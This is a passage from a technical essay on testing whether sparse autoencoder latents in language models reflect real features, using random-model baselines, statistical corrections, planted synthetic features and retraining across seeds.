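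$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the randomised models, entropy tended to be low at every layer. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond more to context and meaning than to particular words. The noise control also had high entropy at every layer, because its latents were active on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone does not show that a latent represents a concept.

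Entropy and auto-interpretation score are more informative together. Among latents from the randomised models, the more tokens a latent covered, the worse its description predicted it. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, and only that model produced some latents that covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A reported concept that is active on many different words, and whose description works across all of them, has passed a test that the average score cannot provide.

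This is a rough test. Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary and say it doesn't measure abstractness directly. A latent for Arabic letters covers many tokens but is hardly abstract, and the model may rely on a latent for a single word. The samples are also small. Even if none of 100 latents from a randomised model has both properties, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The dictionary for the largest Pythia model has about 262,000 latents, so 3% would be nearly 8,000.

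Average auto-interpretation scores can distinguish trained weights from random ones in small models, but often don't in larger ones. Heap and colleagues note that the scores did distinguish them in the earlier one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. In the smallest Pythia model, the randomised versions also scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes them easier to describe. The people who read through the latents of the shuffled one-layer model found many that responded to single tokens and could make little sense of the rest, which agrees with the entropy results.

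How much the results differ between trained and random models also depends on the kind of data. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Heap and colleagues discuss, trained SAEs on models that play board games and found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. In text, a rare word often marks a rare idea, so a method that finds rare tokens will seem to find ideas, but a knight fork in chess has no token of its own, so finding rare tokens isn't enough to detect it.

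### How many random models are enough

One randomised model gives a single number for comparison, and another randomisation might have given a different one. Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. The analyst chooses a statistic $T$ that says how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and computes it for the trained model. The analyst then randomises the model $B$ times, runs the whole method on each random model and computes $T$ each time. The p-value estimates how likely a result at least this good would be if training made no difference:

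$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random models with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}})}{B + 1} .$$

Adding one to the numerator and denominator keeps the p-value above zero, since no finite number of random models could justify a p-value of zero. With 20 random models, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained model must beat all 20 to pass at the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.001 takes 999 random models, which requires little compute for a small classifier but a lot for an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE they trained, so training 999 on one GPU would take about 500 days.

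Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from activations. They first probed BERT, an older language model, for the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none could be distinguished from probes on 20 random versions of the model. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only probes on the middle layers could be distinguished from those on the random versions. For the latitude and longitude of places, they used a small Pythia model and randomised everything except the embeddings. The embeddings already contained a good deal of geographic information, and the last layers of the trained model added to it by more than chance.

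The sentiment result doesn't mean that BERT has no representation of sentiment. The probe used an average over all the tokens in a review, and even in a random network this average depends on which words are present. Words like "awful" can reveal much of a film review's sentiment. The test was also weak, because the p-value rises to 0.095 if just one of the 20 random models does as well as the trained one by chance. But someone who had compared the probe only with guessing would have reported an unsupported discovery in every layer.

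### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the model alone and randomised the dictionary. If learning the dictionary is what uncovers a model's concepts, they reasoned, then a dictionary that has been largely prevented from learning should do much worse. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction stays at its random starting value. Training can adjust only the rule for when the latent is active.
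- **Frozen encoder.** The weights in each latent's rule stay random. Training can adjust the threshold and the direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on standard benchmarks. The auto-interpretation score measured how accurately a language model could tell 50 excerpts that activate a latent from 50 that don't. For probing, they picked the one latent whose average strength differed most between texts with and without a given label, and trained a classifier on it alone. For causal editing, they took a token such as "Paris" and replaced some of its latents' strengths with those from "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at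 leaving the others unchanged.

The restricted versions scored about the same as the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. At face value, learning the dictionary barely improves these scores.

That conclusion is too strong, partly because no single restricted dictionary achieved all of these scores. A frozen decoder scored 0.69 in probing but only 0.55 in causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 in editing but only 0.66 in probing.

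The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction. A direction with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is a direction of length one perpendicular to $r$, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training is free to choose $u$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so training can point $u$ nearly straight at the concept, and the latent then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a close match, but not a partial match of 0.6.

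They also tried tighter limits, and the results show how much the learned part contributes. The last row below is for the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum similarity to random start | Longest possible learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
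| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

A learned part of length only 0.31 brings most of the benefit in reconstruction and causal editing, and both scores drop sharply without it. Korznikov and colleagues improved reconstruction from frozen directions by drawing them to match the overall spread of the activations, which gives the dictionary some information about the data. But the best fully frozen versions explained only about 60% of the variance, compared with 85%.

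Probing accuracy barely changes from row to row because probing and auto-interpretation depend on when a latent is active, not on its direction. Freezing the directions still lets the SAE learn when each latent activates, so it is a poor control for these two scores. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Only about 30% of its latents had an auto-interpretation score above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

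Causal editing has a different weakness. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it never changes the target fact but always preserves the others. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and had probing accuracy exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.49 for causal editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. The small gap on that model is weak evidence about whether the trained dictionary is any good, because there was hardly any room for a large gap.

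So learned directions do matter. The experiment shows that good average scores are weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's concepts, not that trained SAEs are no better than random. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE and looking at the gap on each measure separately.

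The 30% may be the most useful result for someone judging a single candidate feature. Those latents have random weights in their activation rules, yet a language model could still describe them well enough to predict their activations. Some of the best-scoring latents from the restricted dictionaries had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". One should therefore expect a fair number of random latents to have a clear description and a score of 0.7.

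A random dictionary can also do clearly worse than a trained one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match corresponding entries in different collections, giving more weight to rare latents. To test whether any sparse code with this weighting would do as well, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 latents and the same sparsity. They decided in advance that if the random version came within noise of the SAE on at least 8 of 16 comparisons, they would credit the weighting and not the learned features. Setting the rule beforehand helps because someone who already has a view can see almost any gap as large or small. On three biomedical comparisons, which they added later and ran in the same way, the SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

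### Picking one latent out of 73,728

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that a dictionary's size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its many latents will match a label by chance. The same problem arises whenever someone searches a dictionary for a latent related to a behaviour, a topic or a data set.

Suppose an analyst tests 73,728 latents for a relationship to a label, using a threshold of $p = 0.001$, and none of them is related to it. Each has one chance in a thousand of passing, so about 74 will pass. When the analyst reads the top examples for those latents, some will seem to fit the label, because people are good at finding a connection when they expect one.

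The best match from a search looks even more convincing. With 1,000 labelled texts, the correlation between an unrelated latent and the label typically differs from zero by about 0.03. But if the latents are roughly independent, the largest of 73,728 such correlations will be around 0.14. If only one latent had been tested, a correlation of 0.14 would have a p-value of about one in 100,000.

The strictest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For an overall 5% risk of even one false hit, each latent's p-value must be no higher than $0.05/73{,}728$, or about 0.0000007. Many real associations will fail this test. A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among everything reported. If 5,000 latents pass at 0.001 and about 74 of them are false, only about 1.5% of the reported hits are false. If 100 pass, most of them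 are probably due to chance.

The standard way to control this rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst chooses an acceptable share of false hits, $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $qk/m$, and reports the first $k$ latents. With ten latents and $q = 0.1$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.045 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure reports three latents, because the third p-value is within its limit of 0.03 and the fourth exceeds its limit of 0.04. Dividing the threshold by ten would have left two. The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, an assumption that may fail for latents that exclude one another, as absorbed and split latents do.

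### Knockoffs

A method called knockoffs handles related latents differently, by comparing each one with a fake counterpart. Enkhbayar (2025) applied it to SAEs in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*

1. For each latent, generate a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same statistical relationships to the other latents. Swapping any latent with its knockoff must leave the overall distribution unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry.
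2. Train one classifier to predict the label from the latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent $j$, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight on the knockoff.
4. For each possible threshold $t$, count the latents that lose to their knockoffs by at least $t$ (call this number $L_t$) and the latents that win by at least $t$ (call this $N_t$). Report every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

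$$\frac{1 + L_t}{N_t} \le q .$$

The last step works because a latent with no bearing on the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least $t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least $t$. Dividing this number by the total number of latents that win by at least $t$ estimates the share of those winners that are useless.

Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 latents on the smallest Pythia model, 4,096 film reviews with positive or negative labels, and $q = 0.1$. The method selected 129 of the 512 latents it examined, with a threshold of 0.158. If the guarantee holds, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false on average.

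The guarantee may not hold exactly, because it depends on knowing how the latents are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximated this with a bell curve. Latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, while a variable drawn from a bell curve is almost never exactly zero. One could often tell a latent from its knockoff by this difference alone, which the first step is supposed to prevent. The search also covered only the 512 most active latents, less than 2% of the dictionary, so it left out the rare latents where an unfamiliar concept might be. The analysis used one random seed, and the classifier's 77% accuracy was measured on the same reviews that trained it. The paper also reports that the average $W$ was more than five times as large for selected latents as for rejected ones, but a gap of this kind was inevitable because $W$ decided the selection.

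Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents examined are noise or spurious correlations. The method can't establish that, because a latent may miss the threshold when there is too little data, or when another latent carries the same information and the classifier needs only one of them. A latent unrelated to sentiment may also be an excellent detector of something else. "Real" in the paper's title means only that a latent helps to predict the label.

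Nobody has labels for an unknown concept, but the model's own behaviour can sometimes take their place. For example, an analyst could record whether the model refuses a request and look for latents that predict refusal, correcting for the size of the search. This would show that a latent correlates with refusal, but not what the latent represents.

### What a corrected result leaves open

Correcting for the number of tests makes an association between a latent and a task more trustworthy, but it doesn't establish that the latent affects the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, illustrate this with an example from Gemma-2-9B that they chose afterwards. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical search with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure had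 selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues also prove a general limit. If the activations in a data set never vary along some direction, one can construct two models that give identical outputs on all of the data but respond differently when someone pushes an activation along that direction. Statistics computed only from the observed activations and outputs, including those from knockoffs, are the same for both models, so they cannot predict what the push will do. Researchers can get the missing information from the model itself by calculating how sensitive its output is to a small change in the activation.

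Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They worry mainly that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well. They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions it should answer, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors, and then report all the explanations that do about equally well. In the first section, two sets of directions rebuilt the same three activations without error, so such a report would include both. Both sets would beat any random network that they failed to fit, and testing more random networks would not help to choose between them.

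## Planting known features and trying to recover them

Random networks contain nothing to find, so they can't show whether a method returns the right parts when there are some. Nobody has a list of the right parts of a trained model to check against, so researchers make artificial activations from directions they chose, or study networks whose task has a known structure. They then check whether the method recovers the known features.

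### How to plant and score features

1. Choose the planted features. Each is a direction of length one, usually a random one. To imitate superposition, plant more features than there are dimensions.
2. Choose how often each feature occurs, how strong it is when it occurs, and which features tend to occur together.
3. For each artificial activation, draw the features that are present, multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results.
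4. Train the dictionary on these activations alone. Nobody should tune its settings by looking at the planted directions.
5. Compare the latents with the planted features.

The usual score for a planted feature $f_i$ is its cosine similarity to the closest latent direction $d_j$:

$$r_i = \max_j \, \cos(f_i, d_j) .$$

A feature counts as recovered if $r_i$ exceeds a threshold, often 0.8. A latent midway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects an even blend that 0.7 would accept. By chance alone, the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically reaches about 0.35, so a score of 0.4 is very weak evidence of recovery there. In 768 dimensions, the best would reach only about 0.13.

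A dictionary can miss a planted feature, so that no latent matches it, or include a spurious latent, which matches no planted feature. Suppose the planted features are four perpendicular directions A, B, C and D, and the dictionary has two latents along A, one along B and one midway between C and D. At a cosine threshold of 0.8, the dictionary misses two of the four features, but only one of its four latents is spurious. Spurious latents matter more when judging a reported concept, because the concepts a method reports can be real even if it misses most of the others. The best-cosine score doesn't measure how many latents are spurious. To count them, one has to find the planted feature closest to each latent.

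The same small dictionary shows how much a summary score depends on the matching rule. The average best cosine over the four features is 0.85 if latents can be reused, but 0.68 if each latent may match only one feature, because the spare A latent must then be matched to C or D. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that published recovery percentages come from different artificial data and different matching rules, so they don't establish a common recovery rate.

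### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment mentioned in the first section. In both, they planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. Earlier tests had typically planted only about twice as many features as dimensions. The setup was otherwise favorable to the SAEs, because the features occurred independently and each SAE had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

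The comparison covered four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch, so some inputs can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

In the first version, every feature was present on 0.625% of activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active latents for each input makes training less likely to settle on a different set of directions.

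In the second version, the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000, which is closer to what people see in real dictionaries. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, as reported in the first section. TopK explained the same share of the variance as those three, about 71%, but recovered 43% of the features. Nearly all the features that any design recovered were among the most frequent.

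These figures count missed features, but they also imply that many latents matched no planted feature. Unless hundreds of BatchTopK's latents pointed in close to the same three directions, this was true of nearly every latent in its first dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found something similar after training 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features. Reconstruction was almost perfect, yet the median best cosine between latents and planted features was only 0.5 to 0.7, and roughly ten times too many latents were active. None of the SAEs recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged the nested features, although merging gives the lowest loss in the two-feature case. The earlier argument about absorption therefore explains which solution the loss favors, but training may not reach it.

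A latent that is an artifact can still lie in the same subspace as the real features. Gerasimov and colleagues planted all their features within a smaller subspace of the activations. Their SAEs recovered the subspace, but individual latents didn't line up with individual features.

### Why rare features go missing

The loss is an average over activations, so a feature affects it roughly in proportion to how often the feature occurs. In the second version of the experiment, the most common features occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so ignoring one of the rarest adds about 20,000 times less to the loss than ignoring one of the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 23% for about 90%. A dictionary can therefore get much of its explained variance from a few hundred correct latents, while the others reduce the remaining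 error.

Rare features also provide few examples. In a million activations, the rarest would appear about three times, each time mixed with some 20 others, which is hardly enough to work out its direction.

This makes unfamiliar concepts hard to recover, since a concept that nobody has noticed is likely to be rare. Failing to find a rare concept is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it. A rarely active latent that a search does find may not match a real feature either, because most of the dictionaries in this experiment got almost no rare features right. Training the dictionary on text in which the suspected concept is common should help, although it will change what else the dictionary learns.

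The frequencies of the planted features also matter. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which proposes a new method for finding concepts, tests recovery with planted features that are all equally common. A good score on such data may not carry over to rare features, as TopK's fall from 99.9% to 43% shows.

### Correlated and nested features

Real concepts don't occur independently. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features present at a time. To make features occur together, they drew correlated random numbers from a bell curve, one per feature, and counted a feature as present if its number passed a threshold. A feature that should occur 10% of the time has a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. They also arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, in which two children of the same parent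 never occur together.

The SAEs had 4,096 latents, too few to capture most of the planted features, as is probably also true of SAEs trained on language models. Each latent was evaluated as a detector for its closest planted feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the right labels reached 0.974, so the SAEs failed to extract some of the available information. When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs caught more of the true occurrences but also produced more false alarms.

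An F1 of 0.88 is much more encouraging for a reported latent than any result in the 100-dimensional experiment. But the rarest features in this data set occur about once in 2,000 activations, and the SAEs trained on 200 million activations, so even those features appeared about 100,000 times in training. The result provides little evidence about a concept that occurs once in a million tokens.

The matching pursuit SAE had the highest explained variance of the five designs but recovered the planted features poorly. It picks its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. It was improving the fit by using accidental overlaps between directions.

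Planted features can test benchmarks as well as dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a perfect dictionary from the planted directions and ran it through some standard benchmarks alongside 35 trained SAEs. One benchmark measures how well switching off latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. At the benchmark's usual setting, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained SAEs. Another benchmark uses 16 latents to detect a single planted feature. Almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate, but when latents were matched one-to-one with planted features, the SAEs' average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A group of latents can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly even when the dictionary's directions only roughly match the true ones.

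### Board games

Artificial activations don't come from a trained network. Games avoid this problem because a network can learn from lists of moves, while the researcher can still work out the true position from the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this approach with a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used it in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* to evaluate SAEs on Othello and on a chess model that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time.

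They listed facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and computed two scores. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each fact and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision, then used those latents to rebuild the positions in 1,000 other games. The table gives the best chess results for piece positions.

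| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Classifiers trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first two rows are the numbers behind the earlier claim that SAEs on board-game models find far more with trained weights than with random ones. The difference between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that few latents represented a single fact on the list, but many reliably indicated one. For example, a latent for a common arrangement of several pieces would reliably indicate where each of those pieces is.

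Even when the board is known, a high score can be misleading. Shi and colleagues point to the chess study's result at the network's first layer, where classifiers find little information about the board. The SAE still scored 0.52 for reconstruction, because many pieces are on their starting squares and a guess based on the early moves is often right. When the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

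Board-game tests are better at revealing features that an SAE missed than features it invented, because Karvonen and colleagues chose the list of facts, and a latent that matches none of them could be either an artifact or chess knowledge missing from the list. The scores also don't separate SAE designs well. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka, TopK and three other designs performed about equally on the chess model at low L0, although TopK and Matryoshka were at opposite extremes in the equal-frequency test.

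Known facts can also help an analyst choose a dictionary before looking for unknown concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2, describes training SAEs until their latents stopped improving at detecting 93 labelled chess concepts. The researchers used a separate set of concepts for their main analysis, so they didn't evaluate the dictionary on the same concepts they had used to choose it.

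### Networks with a known algorithm

In a small enough network, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm and then check whether a dictionary reflects it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* uses a toy transformer that copies pairs of tokens in order. The network stores order in the relative strengths of the two tokens' features, with no separate feature for order. SAEs trained on it learned latents whose strength, not just whether they were active, corresponded to the order. An analyst who looked only at when each latent was active could have missed this, or reported order as a separate feature of the network.

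The experimenter can also be wrong about what is in the data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a LessWrong post, reported that SAEs learned combinations of features instead of the true features. A commenter worked through the mathematics, and an author agreed that in one data set the true features were not the ones the authors had meant to plant.

A simple check is to compute the training loss of the planted dictionary itself. If the trained SAE has a lower loss, the planted dictionary does not minimize the loss, and either the loss or the choice of planted features needs to be reconsidered. If the trained SAE has a higher loss, training failed to find a better solution.

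### Does failure on artificial data count?

Most artificial activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what an SAE assumes about activations. Passing the test shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, but real activations may break them, for example when a concept's representations lie along a curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and add that nobody knows how many features to plant or how correlated to make them, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They argue that failure is still informative, because if an SAE can't recover features in the setting it was designed for, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a language model.

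That reply is persuasive only if the artificial case is easier. The test by Korznikov and colleagues was already harder than a real model in one respect, although they think more realism would only add to its difficulty. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine of more than a third with its closest neighbour. The figure is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same figure in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

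Crowding doesn't explain all of the results, though. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. With 20 latents active, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three. Matryoshka came last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best of their five designs on the same data. The two groups used different training settings and matching rules, so it is too early to choose a design based on either ranking.

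It is also unclear whether TopK's success extends to language models. On Gemma, TopK dictionaries with frozen random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simple artificial data. I think this goes further than the evidence, because they also argue that those scores can't be used to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. Across all these data sets, though, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery.

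### Planting a feature that resembles the candidate

The most relevant test of a single claim is to plant features similar to the candidate in the real model's activations. Suppose the candidate is active on one token in 10,000.

1. Record how often the candidate is active, how strong it is, whether it comes in runs of neighbouring tokens and which other latents accompany it.
2. Draw 100 new directions. Random directions in a large model are nearly perpendicular to everything else, which probably makes them too easy to find, so give them about as much overlap with existing latents as the candidate has. For an overlap of 0.6, add 0.6 times an existing latent's direction to 0.8 times a random direction perpendicular to it.
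3. Assign tokens to each direction in a pattern like the candidate's. On those tokens, add the direction to the activation, with strengths drawn from the candidate's own. This changes only about 1% of tokens in total.
4. Train a new dictionary with the same code and settings that produced the candidate.
5. Count the planted directions that have a latent with a cosine of at least 0.8 that is also active on the right tokens. As a control, draw another 100 directions and assign tokens to them without adding anything, and count how many of those pass.

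If the method recovers 9 of the 100 planted features and none of the controls, its detection rate is about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16%. At that rate, failing to find a similar concept in another model would be very weak evidence that the concept is absent. Such a failure would be informative if the detection rate were 90%.

A method can have a high detection rate and still produce many latents that match no real feature, so a high rate doesn't show that the candidate is real. Estimating how many such latents it produces requires fully artificial data, with frequencies and correlations as close to the real ones as possible. The analyst counts how many of the latents about as rare as the candidate match a planted feature. If 80 out of 1,000 do, a latent this rare has about an 8% chance of being real before any other evidence is considered. That estimate depends on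 the analyst's guesses about the real features, so the test is worth repeating with several different guesses.

The same approach can test the naming step. The analyst plants a direction on tokens that follow a rule, such as numbers in the second half of a sentence, rather than on random tokens, and checks whether the automatic description states the rule.

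## Retraining the decomposition to see what comes back

Unlike the last step of a planted-feature test, retraining doesn't rely on guesses about what a model's real features are like. The analyst changes something unrelated to the model, usually the seed (the number that fixes a training run's random starting point), then trains the dictionary again and checks whether the candidate comes back.

### Matching latents between runs

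An SAE computes the same reconstruction whatever order its latents come in, so latent 4,071 in one run has no connection with latent 4,071 in the next. The analyst has to find the candidate's counterpart by comparing directions:

1. Train $N$ more SAEs with the same code, data and settings, each from a new seed.
2. In each new dictionary, find the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the candidate's.
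3. Count the candidate as having returned if this similarity is at least 0.7, the usual threshold.
4. Divide the number of returns by $N$ to get the reappearance rate.

Under this rule, two latents can have the same best match. Researchers who compare whole dictionaries often use the Hungarian algorithm instead, which gives each latent a different partner and maximizes the total similarity. Suppose latents A and B have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to latent X in the new dictionary, and 0.3 and 0.1 to latent Y. The best-match rule pairs both with X, so both count as returned. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, so A counts as lost even though it is very similar to X. Such cases are uncommon in real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied both rules to theirs, about 98% of the latents matched under either rule were matched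 under both. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test, which requires a latent's direction and its encoder weights to match the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

The threshold needs its own null control. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles among its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match at the 0.7 threshold. They also checked that genuine matches were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation between the activation strengths of two matched latents was 0.90, compared with close to zero for a latent and its second-best match.

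Latents from different seeds that match closely in direction can still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models by removing a latent's contribution from the activations, separately removing the contribution of its match from another seed, and comparing the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

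Some algebra shows why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the two latents' strengths across all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the analyst removes them, the squared difference relative to the first latent's contribution is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

If both latents are active on the same tokens in the same proportions, then $\rho = 1$, and the smallest value this can take for any $r$ is $1 - c^2$. At $c = 0.7$ that is 0.51, about twice Li's limit. When Li fitted a rule to predict which pairs would pass, the best threshold for the directions was 0.96.

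### What ten reruns can establish

If a latent returns with probability $p$ in each independent run, the probability that it returns in none of ten runs is $(1-p)^{10}$, which equals 0.05 when $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$. So if the candidate returns in none of ten reruns, its return rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, if it returns in all ten, the rate is above about 74%. Returning in five of ten is compatible with rates from about 19% to 81%.

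The run in which somebody found a candidate latent doesn't count as a return, since the latent was certain to be in it. Studies that compare three seeds therefore give each latent only two chances to return, and missing both shows only that its return rate is below 78%. Showing that the rate is above 95% takes 59 returns in a row. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues report, ten reruns would take one GPU five days, and 59 would take about a month.

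An analyst who can't retrain the decomposition can get a hint from a single dictionary. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a latent would return, using six measurements from one run, such as how often and how strongly the latent is active. Given one latent that returned and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time, against 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded latents returned more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be more reliable. The classifier also worked on larger models of the same family. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing at first, but was right 77% of the time once they rescaled the measurements for that model.

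### Latents that return and latents that don't

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. By their strict test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

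If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in any given run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), much less than the 35% observed. Some latents must therefore return nearly every time and others almost never.

Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many of the unmatched ones were readable too. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but the latent paired with it in the second run had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on short fragments inside longer words. A latent with a clear description may therefore not return in another run, and any single run may miss readable latents that another would find. Paulo and Belrose chose this example to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

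The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 give a much finer measurement, because each latent has 95 chances to return. About 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. The other 38% fell in between, so latents don't divide cleanly into those that return and those that don't. On average, a latent returned in about 75% of the runs.

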